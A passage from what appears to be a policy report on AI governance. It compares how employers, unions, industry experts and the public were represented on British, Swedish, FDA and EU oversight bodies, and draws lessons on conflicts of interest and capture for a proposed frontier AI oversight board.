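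Robens had wanted a single authority, but the Act gave policy to the commission and inspections to a separate body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). One reason, according to Myers (2022) in *Unravelling the maze*, was to keep inspectors independent of the interests on the commission. The Act barred the commission from intervening in individual cases, so an employers' representative could argue for a weaker rule but couldn't stop a prosecution, whereas the brokers on the NASD's district committees could stop a disciplinary case.

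The commission's first chair, the former union leader Bill Simpson, chose to decide by consensus. *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001* (Sirrs, 2016) reports that members followed instructions from their own organisations and met every fortnight to work through long, technical agendas. It also reports that advisory committees, which included academics, doctors and other specialists as well as employers and unions, settled most disagreements before a proposal reached the commission. A former CBI member recalled that they "were all pals outside the meeting".

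Consensus helped the system survive the industrial conflict of the 1970s and several changes of government. In 1982 both the CBI and the TUC told a parliamentary committee that the Act had improved safety. But consensus also made the commission slower and less ambitious. The committee accused the TUC of defending the CBI's attitude to safety better than the CBI did. That might show how well the two sides had learned to work together, or that the unions had stopped pressing employers.

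Ministers controlled the commission's funding, so it had little protection against a hostile government. The Conservatives cut that funding after taking office in 1979, and inspectors visited and prosecuted fewer employers. Critics of the consensual approach argue that it left safety standards exposed to such a decline, since employers and unions can agree on a good rule that nobody then enforces. Sirrs replies that the unions accepted the arrangement because it gave them more influence than before.

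### People without a seat

Rules made in 1977 gave recognised unions the sole right to appoint workplace safety representatives. By 1982 there were more than 130,000, according to the TUC. Workplaces without a recognised union got none, and Peter Jacques, a union member of the commission, told Sirrs there had been "no question of non-unionists" taking part. Regulations on consulting workers in non-union workplaces came only in 1996.

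The public was also poorly represented. After a series of disasters in the 1980s, the government added a seat for the public interest in 1990 and gave it to Rachel Waterhouse, a former chair of the Consumers' Association. Sirrs sees this as an implicit admission that the local authority members had not represented the public well.

An ordinary government department can face a serious conflict of interest when it both promotes an industry and regulates its safety. Inquiries into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and a rail crash at Clapham showed this problem in offshore and railway safety, which the commission did not at first control. The commission and HSE later took over both areas. Employers had three seats on the commission, but it did not have to promote their industries.

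In 2008 the government merged the commission into HSE. The commissioners became non-executive directors. According to Myers, the directors concentrate more on governance and less on developing policy. Ministers still consult employers' and workers' organisations about appointments.

### How much of the fall in deaths the commission caused

Accidents killed 495 workers in Britain in 1981 and 126 in 2025/26, according to HSE (2026). Spence (2022), in *What difference did Robens make?*, calculates that the rate of fatal injuries per worker fell by 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8% a year. But deaths were already falling by 3.5% a year in the 1960s. If that had continued, the rate would have fallen by about 80%.

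Many workers also moved into safer jobs. Farming, mining, manufacturing, construction and similar industries provided 39% of Britain's jobs in 1974 and 16% by the end of the period. In the late 1960s, about 150 people a year died in mines and quarries alone, roughly as many as in all British workplaces in the late 2010s.

This effect can be large. Suppose mining kills 50 of every 100,000 workers each year and office work kills one. If a fifth of the workforce are miners and the rest work in offices, the overall rate is 10.8 deaths per 100,000. If the share of miners drops to 2%, the rate drops to about 2, a fall of more than 80%, although neither mines nor offices have become safer.

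Reported rates of non-fatal injury fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Researchers at the University of Warwick estimated that changes in people's occupations alone would have produced a fall of about 20%, or roughly 60% of the improvement.

Other countries went through similar economic changes, so comparing Britain with them is a fairer test. The table gives the average yearly fall in injury rates, though the periods differ.

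| Country | Fatal injuries | Non-fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.8% (1974–2020) | 4.0% (1986–2020) |
| France | 4.4% (1974–2015) | 2.4% (1990–2015) |
| Germany | 7.2% (1990–2015) | 4.4% (1990–2015) |
| Spain | 4.5% (1980–2019) | 2.0% (1983–2019) |
| United States | 1.1% (1992–2018) | 3.0% (1972–2018) |

Britain's record on deaths is similar to those of France and Spain, and deaths also fell by between 4% and 5% a year in Canada, Japan and Poland. Britain did better than most on non-fatal injuries. In 2018 its rate of fatal injuries was about half the European Union average, even after adjusting for the mix of industries. But Britain already compared well with other countries before 1974.

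Spence, who was HSE's chief statistician, concludes that the system created after the Robens report deserves part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. That seems reasonable, but besides setting up the board, the 1974 Act extended the law to millions of workers and brought most of the inspectors together. Spence did not examine how other countries ran their systems, and some may also have given employers and unions seats. The British figures therefore show that a board with employers on it is compatible with a good safety record, but not that the board caused it.

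### Eight years to act on asbestos

Spence's figures leave out diseases that take decades to develop. In 2024, mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in Britain, about seventeen times as many as died in workplace accidents in 2025/26.

The worst neglect predated the commission. A parliamentary investigation in 1976 found that inspectors had known for some time about poor dust control at Acre Mill, an asbestos factory in Yorkshire, and had trained new inspectors there. They never prosecuted the owner in the thirty years before the factory closed in 1970.

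In May 1976 the commission set up an advisory committee on asbestos, which Simpson chaired. Its final report, in October 1979, recommended halving the limit for white asbestos in the air to one fibre per millilitre and cutting the limit for brown asbestos from two fibres to half a fibre. According to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, these limits were due to take effect on 1 January 1983. The government also made regulations in 1983 to license some asbestos work, and banned imports of blue and brown asbestos in 1985. It did not carry out the rest of the recommendations until 1987.

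The government had planned to act through European directives, which took years to negotiate. But the new British limits took effect eight months before European governments agreed on the directives, so Britain could presumably have adopted its limits earlier. It is unclear how much harm the delay did. HSE says that many of today's deaths come from exposure before the 1980s, and most of that exposure would have happened even if the commission had acted in 1979.

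The unions had three seats on the commission throughout the delay. A consensus rule let them block a weak limit but not impose a strict one. A veto favours whichever side is happier with the existing rules. Frontier AI has few binding rules, so that side would often be the developers. One remedy would be a strict default that takes effect if the board fails to agree by a deadline.

A seat also does little to correct misleading science. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, argues that the British asbestos industry obscured the harm by exploiting studies of disease among its workers. A union could challenge such studies only with its own scientists or help from independent ones.

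### The Low Pay Commission

Britain's Low Pay Commission is another three-sided body, but its neutral experts have their own seats. It has three members from the employers' side, three from the workers' side and three independents, including the chair. It commissions research, takes evidence and recommends a minimum wage each autumn, and the government then makes the decision.

The members are often senior. One group of appointments included the CBI's head of human resources policy, the leader of the shopworkers' union, the deputy head of the TUC and the chief executive of a gambling company, according to Personnel Today's *Four new members appointed to Low Pay Commission*. People this senior can judge what their own side will accept, and employers and unions are more likely to respect a deal they have made.

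For its first report, the commission reviewed more than 500 written submissions and visited businesses and workers around the country. Eurofound noted at the time that all nine members agreed on the recommendations. A quarter of a century later, the Low Pay Commission's *NMW LPC Report 2025* (2025) also describes the commission's recommendations as a consensus of all the members, as does the report for 2024. One of the three worker seats was empty in 2024, which the commission said made its task more difficult. The worker side returned to full membership in 2025.

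The government usually accepts the recommendations but doesn't have to. In 2015, the commission recommended £2.80 an hour for apprentices, and the government set the rate at £3.30. The government can also change the commission's instructions. It used to let the commission weigh the evidence and negotiate, but later set a target for the main rate.

The evidence on jobs is fairly reassuring. The Low Pay Commission's *LPC summary of evidence 2025* (2025) finds that working hours have changed little, though more people want longer hours than they can get, and that firms commonly respond to minimum wage increases by adjusting profits, prices or productivity. In the Commission's *Criteria for a higher NLW target* (2026), the worker members say the targets raised pay without strong evidence of substantial job losses, while the employers call the targets arbitrary and unresponsive to economic conditions.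 Evidently the two sides can agree on a rate while disagreeing about the method.

Some critics thought the commission was too cautious. The Resolution Foundation's *Minimum Wage ACT II* (2014) said many employers were under little pressure to pay their lowest-paid staff more than "the minimum wage plus a penny". It still called the commission successful. The paper was part of a review led by George Bain, the commission's first chair.

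The commission has an easier task than an AI board would. It bargains mainly over numbers, so if the unions want a rise of 6% and the employers want 2%, they can settle on a figure in between. Both sides have good statistics on pay and employment, and the independents can check what each side says about them. Members also know that if they can't agree, the government will choose a rate itself. An AI board could bargain this way over the length of a testing period or the size of a fee, but it would find it much harder to compromise between releasing a dangerous model and withholding it.

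### Why Swedish employers gave up their seats

Swedish employers and unions used to sit on the boards of government agencies that dealt with work and employment. In 1991 the Swedish Confederation of Employers (SAF) withdrew its representatives. The next year parliament restructured those boards, and the unions lost their seats too.

Leaders of SAF, the Swedish employers' confederation, said they had become hostages. Its chairman, Ulf Laurin, complained that the other board members usually outvoted the employers, whose presence then made the decisions look legitimate. Göran Tunhammar, who became SAF's president in 1990, said the work safety agency had issued rules that probably went beyond the law, and had answered objections by saying that employers and unions had agreed to them. If his account was true, the agency was relying on that agreement instead of checking whether its rules were legal.

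Researchers disagree about what drove the decision. Bo Rothstein and Jonas Bergström argue that SAF was reacting to a loss of influence. During the 1980s, power had moved from the boards to the officials who ran the agencies, so SAF was getting less in return for its support. They accept that SAF also wanted to weaken the main union federation, but give this little weight.

In *Undermining corporatism*, Johansson uses SAF's own archives to argue that its withdrawal from the boards was a deliberate strategy. The planners thought the boards were still powerful but were controlled by unions and sympathetic officials. According to an internal memo from 1990, the boards kept a socialist majority even under non-socialist governments. Another memo, written for the final decision in 1991, proposed relying on lobbying and public campaigns instead. SAF had been preparing for such work since the 1970s,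 and had set up a lobbying unit and a free-market think tank in 1978.

The archives are good evidence of a strategy, though they mostly record the views of the faction that won, and many people within SAF had doubts. The two explanations are compatible, because employers who got little from their seats had less to lose by giving them up, and effective lobbying gave them another way to influence policy.

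SAF's planners expected some business people to join the new boards as individuals. The 1991 memo proposed that SAF's staff stay in contact with them and invite them to discussions. These members would not formally represent employers, but they might know very well what employers wanted. An AI board that replaced company representatives with independent people from the industry could have the same problem. Requiring members to disclose their meetings with developers would help.

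Frontier AI developers also have good access to politicians, so they might leave a board that often outvoted them. Leaving could also remove their opponents, as it did in Sweden, where the unions lost their seats after the employers left. A statute for an AI board could prevent this by keeping the other members and the rules in place if the developers left.

### Who could speak for the public on an AI board

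Austin argues that a few executives and officials now make the main decisions about AI without the public. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is a strong reason to give the public a voice, but choosing board members and negotiating on the board can't be done by poll.

British unions were unusually well suited to representing workers on the safety commission. In 1979 they had 13.3 million members, more than half of all employees. Members' dues paid for professional safety officers, and workplace representatives could report whether a rule was working. By 1994 membership had fallen to 8.3 million. In the late 1990s Frank Davies, who chaired the commission, asked who else had the TUC's knowledge, commitment and ability to represent people. No organisation in AI obviously has all three.

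Unions are one possibility, because they still have members, money and experience of bargaining. They would be well placed to speak about lost jobs or the use of AI to monitor employees. They have less claim to speak for the public about biological weapons or attacks on hospitals, which threaten their members no more than anybody else. The developers' engineers are closer to the old safety representatives, because they see the hazards first. But many of them own shares in their employers and gain if a model is released sooner. They might be more useful with a protected right to report problems to the board than with a vote on it.

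Civil society groups could represent consumers, children, civil liberties or people worried about a catastrophe. One person could hardly represent both a children's charity, which might care most about how chatbots talk to teenagers, and a group concerned with extinction, which might accept weaker rules on chatbots in exchange for stricter limits on dangerous research. Many civil society groups also depend on a few donors and have no large membership that could vote out a leader who had grown too close to the companies.

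Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which have far more money and expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute already employs people who test frontier models. These governments also answer to voters who would suffer from an American company's mistake. But they may want that company to build a data centre or give them early access to its models, and Congress might not let foreign officials vote on rules for American firms.

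Open-source developers have the technical knowledge, but they would probably side with other developers on any rule that burdened them all. Giving them a seat would make the industry's side more representative, but it would not give the public a seat.

The objection that no group can do what the unions did is largely right. A compulsory levy on the industry could close part of the gap by paying for technical staff who worked only for the public's representatives and had the same access to models as the board's own testers. Several civil society groups could then share the seats without each hiring its own experts. Allied governments could lend testers without needing a vote on the board. The unions' millions of members would be much harder to replace. They gave their representatives a reason to keep pressing their case and could tell them when a rule had failed.

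## Drug companies: FDA advisory committees and how members with ties vote

The outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs are supposed to be impartial, unlike members of the British and Swedish boards, who openly represented employers or unions. But some of these experts own shares in drug companies or work for them as consultants. The experts vote in public, and the FDA has disclosed many of their ties, so researchers can measure how often those with ties side with a company.

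### Who votes and who decides

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, on subjects such as cancer drugs and medical devices. A committee typically discusses whether the agency should approve a particular product. According to BioPharma Dive, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) presents its data, FDA reviewers scrutinise it, and members ask questions and then vote. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that each of the two committees on opioids has eleven core voting members, including one who represents consumers. The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting.

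The committees only advise, but the FDA usually agrees with them. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the votes from 2010 to 2021, told a conference that the FDA's decisions matched 86% of them a year later, according to the medical publication AJMC. The FDA declined to approve 67% of the drugs that got a negative vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more often the one in favour of approval. The FDA also consults the committees less than it used to, sending them about half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021.

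Many committees also have an industry representative who can speak but not vote. A 1997 law requires committees that review new drugs to have one who is not directly affected by the matter under discussion. The FDA's conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to these representatives, since their role is to speak for the industry.

### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before a meeting, voting members fill in a form about their investments, consulting work, grants and other ties to the topic, including those of their close family. FDA staff rely on these forms and don't check other sources. If they find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member from the meeting (a recusal) or grant a waiver. A waiver is legal if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's advice, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. The FDA must publish the details of the interest and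 its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

In January 2025, the FDA gave a waiver to an advisory committee member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the sponsor. The stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, and the FDA thought it needed the member's expertise.

A separate procedure covers relationships that might create only the appearance of bias. The FDA can authorise a member with such a relationship to take part, but ethics regulations generally prevent it from publishing the details. For 17 opioid meetings between 2018 and 2025, it issued 496 invitations and recused members 15 times. It also granted one waiver and seven of these authorisations, so the public could read about only one of the eight exceptions.

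The FDA doesn't explain how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. It withdrew its ten-step procedure in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

### Counting the votes again

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict. Participants with conflicts made up 28% of attendances, but only about 1% of committee members had to stay away.

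At 76 of the meetings, members voted yes or no on a specific drug. Lurie and colleagues recounted these votes without the members who had ties to the sponsor or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the outcome never changed. Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its policies were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie replied that nobody would accept biased jurors just because they had not changed the verdict.

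The FDA then paid for a larger study. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, extended the data to early 2008 and added meetings on devices and biological products such as vaccines. Leaving out the members with ties changed seven of 139 outcomes, four against the product and three in its favour. Six of the seven involved an even split, either with those members or without them. In the seventh, the committee voted 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, exceeded its risks in young children, and the vote would have gone the other way without the members with ties.

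The larger study also shows that changes in margin are easy to misread. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug, removing two members makes the margin 10–0, which looks less favourable even though nobody disagreed. Across all meetings attended by members with ties to the sponsor, Ackerley and colleagues found that removing those members made the margin less favourable to the product at 49 meetings and more favourable at 19. Excluding unanimous votes, the figures were 19 and 18.

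Other votes have depended more on members with ties. An FDA cancer committee reviewed whether three immunotherapies should keep some of their approved uses. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep them more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for members without conflicts. One of the six votes would have had a different result without the members who had waivers.

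### Ties to one company or to several

The largest of these studies, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more likely to do so.

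Pham-Kanter reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The table's last column gives the equivalent probabilities, assuming a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
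| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

The Milbank Quarterly paper *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* found that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were also more likely to vote in its favour. But members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

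These results are compatible with the finding that members with ties rarely change an outcome. At a typical meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of members had a conflict, which is fewer than two people on a committee of thirteen. If two members with conflicts were each ten percentage points more likely to support the sponsor, together they would add only about one vote every five meetings. Three members of the sponsor's advisory board would add about one vote at every meeting, which could change the outcome when the vote is close.

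*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a 2026 review of 18 studies, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. That is fair for ties in general, but the result for advisory boards is large enough to take seriously.

### Money or prior opinion

None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. When a company hires advisers, it often chooses doctors who already think well of its drug and might have voted for it without a fee.

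Members' prior opinions may affect their votes. Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than members without conflicts to vote for the sponsor's drug, although approving it would presumably hurt the competitor. The FDA cited this as evidence that members don't vote for their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggest instead that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. The difference was smaller in Ackerley and colleagues' larger sample, and was statistically significant in one test but not in another.

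Companies may also seek out the most capable experts, so *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a model that estimates each member's skill separately from any bias associated with their ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that members with several ties might depend less on any one company, or might be more expert or more sceptical. She also warned that a biased expert could collect ties to other companies to look balanced.

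A better test would follow the same members over time and check whether they became more favourable to a company after it began to pay them. The answer would affect the remedy. If shares cause the bias, a member could sell them before voting, but if the member already favoured the drug, selling would not remove the bias and the FDA would have to choose somebody else. Either way, members of a sponsor's advisory board should probably not vote on its drug.

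### What stricter rules cost

Excluding an expert can leave a committee without knowledge it needs. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar could harm the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and tightened the limit each year until 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, which was presumably the opposite of what Congress wanted. Less expert members may have been slower to spot weaknesses in a sponsor's evidence. Comparing votes before and after the law can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the drugs that reached the committees. But Cooper and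 Golec also found that members' characteristics, especially their expertise, explained votes better than financial conflicts did.

In one study, FDA advisory committee members who had conflicts under the agency's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. A rule that excluded members for any industry tie could therefore remove some of the people most likely to vote against approval.

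Researchers disagree about how hard it is to find experts without conflicts. A review for the FDA concluded that committees with no conflicts would be slow and expensive to assemble and might be impossible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*. Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because 20% or fewer of the participants had conflicts on seven of the 16 committees they studied. The share ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, so the supply of independent experts probably varies considerably by field.

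Congress removed the limit on waivers in 2012, but from 2015 to 2024 the FDA never gave them to more than about 4% of participants in a year. Between 2018 and 2024, the cancer committee received the most waivers of any drug committee, 24 for 673 invitations. The FDA still has seats to fill, and in September it announced a nationwide search for scientific experts and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). The limit had been gone for 14 years by then, so it is unlikely to explain many of today's vacancies.

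### The 2025 decision to remove industry employees

In April 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told the agency to stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates to its advisory committees, except where the law requires them. According to the FDA, Makary said that the scientific evaluation of new products should be independent and that industry employees could still attend meetings as members of the public. He also cited low public trust.

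The main objection was that the decision would change very little, because most of the industry seats were non-voting and required by law, as pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* pointed out. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, also doubted that it would have much effect, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*. Her research supports that view, since it found the strongest association between ties and votes among outside experts who advised a sponsor, and the decision did not apply to them. The committees probably didn't lose much knowledge either, since sponsors could still present their data.

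Later in 2025, the FDA's leaders said they wanted to "get away" from having outside experts vote on individual drugs, as the American Action Forum reports. That year the agency held five meetings of "expert panels", which it says are not subject to the federal law on advisory committees.

In July 2026 the FDA held a contentious committee vote on whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel was to include experts who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses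 broader use of certain peptides*). In a vote that close, a few enthusiasts could have decided the result. Even if industry employees are removed from a committee, a government can still choose members who already favour the answer it wants.

Makary had also promised patients and caregivers a larger role, but they can have ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at whether these representatives were active in advocacy groups that took drug companies' money. At some meetings, more than half were, according to RAPS. FINRA's public members present a similar problem, because their title doesn't guarantee their independence. Members of the public who speak at the meetings may also have ties, and the 2026 review found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of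 giving favourable testimony.

The FDA's leadership has kept changing. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in September 2026, and by 1 December Sara Brenner had the job for the second time (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). One commissioner can drop a policy that another introduced, so an AI body would do better to put its conflict-of-interest rules in a statute or charter.

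### From one drug to a rule for every AI developer

An FDA committee usually judges one company's product, so a decision that helps that company may hurt its competitors. This could be why members with ties to several companies vote much like members with none. But those ties would not offset each other on a rule that costs every company money.

Suppose an adviser owns $100 of shares in each of three AI developers. If an oversight body blocks one developer's model, the adviser's shares in that company might lose $4 while those in each rival gain $2. The adviser breaks even, so has no financial reason to vote either way. If the body instead delays every new model for safety tests, and each holding loses $4, the adviser loses $12. Opposing interests can help an overseer, as the models of biased experts showed, but here all three holdings give the adviser a financial reason to vote against the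 delay.

The FDA's closest equivalent may be a 2005 meeting on the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had consulted for at least one manufacturer cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This was only one meeting, and the consultants may have liked the drugs before they worked for the manufacturers. But the 37-point gap is much larger than the roughly ten-point gap Pham-Kanter found for members with ties only to the sponsor.

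When an AI body makes a decision about one model, it could therefore exclude anyone who advises the developer or owns part of it, and judge other ties case by case. When it sets a rule for the whole industry, it should treat a substantial tie to any developer as a conflict.

The second rule would be hard to apply, because frontier AI probably has fewer independent experts than medicine. Doctors can learn about a class of drugs in hospitals and universities without working for a manufacturer. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model or tested one before its release, and most of them had to work for a developer or get its permission. Some likely candidates, such as Paul Christiano, have ties to a developer. An AI body could grant waivers to a few such people and publish its reasons, ideally using them as advisers without a vote on industry-wide rules.

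Copying the FDA's non-voting industry seat would also be difficult, because its holder must not be directly affected by the matter being discussed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a decision about one would affect all the others. An AI body could instead treat developers as the FDA treats sponsors, letting them present their results and answer questions before members vote. It should also publish each member's votes and financial ties so that researchers could check whether its conflict rules were working.

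## Public AI regulators: the European Union and the bills before Congress

Like the FDA, the European Union listens to outside experts on AI and then makes its own decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers can advise it but have no vote. Three proposals in Congress would also leave the final decision to officials. Leaving the decision to officials removes the problem of industry votes, but they still have to learn about the models, often from the companies that built them.

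### Who decides and who advises in Europe

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its models. The Commission can then restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Industry's formal place is on the 174-member Advisory Forum. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members and, among the commercial ones, between small and large companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission must also consult it before requesting a new technical standard. The three European standards organisations have permanent seats, so they can comment on requests they will later receive.

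The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group with a member on the advisory forum, doubts that the forum is balanced. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts only 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. This is a rough measure, because it can leave out universities, which may count as non-commercial, and include trade associations registered as non-profits.

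ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission took nearly nine months to choose the members. In April, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, from civil society groups, said the AI Office had not properly explained the timetable. Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing guidelines on high-risk systems, and the EU was working on changes to the Act. Large companies could still make their case through their lobbyists in Brussels, so the delay probably did more harm to groups that had no other regular way to be heard.

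A separate 60-member scientific panel advises on general-purpose models. It can warn the AI Office about serious risks, help design tests and recommend which models should face the strictest rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) started the ban on the day a candidate applied. Candidates also had to declare jobs, consulting work and research funding from the past five years, plus current investments and relevant family ties. The Commission publishes members' declarations and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

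The ban doesn't include a cooling-off period, so someone could leave a developer one day and apply the next. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI, though both had left before applications opened. The ban covers an expert's own contracts but doesn't expressly cover their employer's. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for developers. The Commission can take such ties into account when it assigns work. If the ban had excluded everyone with a past or indirect tie, the panel would have lost some of the few people who have examined frontier models closely.

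Nationality also limits the choice of experts. At least 48 of the 60 must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists eleven members from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair.

The panel's access to information depends on the AI Office. If a member working on a task wants the Commission to demand information from a developer, a third of the panel must support the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it on security grounds. So the panel's members could be independent and expert but still know less about a new model than its developer does. The panel can issue a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, if a majority of its members support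 it.

### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it is obeying the law. Other developers must show this another way.

Work on the code began in September 2024 with about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, in four working groups, wrote the text. Four of the thirteen, including Bengio, now sit on the scientific panel. Developers couldn't vote on the drafts, but they could attend separate workshops with the chairs.

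In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access. Other participants could comment in writing, but at the larger meetings they often had to type questions into an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission said the code was mainly for model providers, so the chairs needed to hear from them directly. It had promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

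That explanation is reasonable for questions such as how long a test takes or what information a developer can collect. But a company can use the same meeting to argue for a weaker rule, and minutes may not show which argument persuaded the chairs. Publishing the reason for each major change and who asked for it would have helped more.

The chairs published three drafts before the final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The most disputed change concerned systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination as one of these risks, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues cite the drafting of the code as an example of government weakening its own rules. They say the drafters diluted the code at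 each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

The final version partly reversed the change. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but largely decide for themselves which of those risks are systemic. They must always assess four other risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final code also dropped a measure from earlier drafts that asked developers to check the copyright status of certain data they got from others.

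Applying Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture here requires a benchmark for the public interest, and the AI Act provides one. The Act defines systemic risks to include harm to fundamental rights, so making those risks optional moved the code away from the law. But the Act also says that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too, and the Act has other rules for such systems. The chairs therefore had a respectable legal reason to treat discrimination differently from the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon.

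The copyright change is harder to explain as a correction. If checking data from outside suppliers was impractical, the chairs could have required a simpler check. Still, developers didn't necessarily cause the change just because it suits them. The US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken its approach, and European politicians were worried about competitiveness. The evidence is consistent with some industry influence, but the code kept its main safety requirements, which is closer to weak capture than strong capture.

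The list of signatories doesn't settle the question. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Its refusal shows that the code didn't suit every developer, but a code could suit most large developers and still burden a rival.

One provision requires developers of the most capable models to have outsiders test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and can't find a qualified tester. The second exception is sensible while testers are scarce. If large developers are still using it in a few years, when there are more testers to hire, it will look more like a loophole.

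Signatories still meet separately. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that a Signatory Taskforce met for the fourth time to discuss the code's safety and copyright chapters. In July, according to ECNL, the Advisory Forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. The taskforce may well be a good place to sort out practical problems, but civil society groups need to be able to see what it decides.

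### Washington's advisory board and testing office

The United States briefly put the heads of AI companies on a government board. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to its AI Safety and Security Board, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, academics, elected officials and the head of Delta Air Lines also had seats. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport.

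That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safety among cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Two months later the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, which ended the board.

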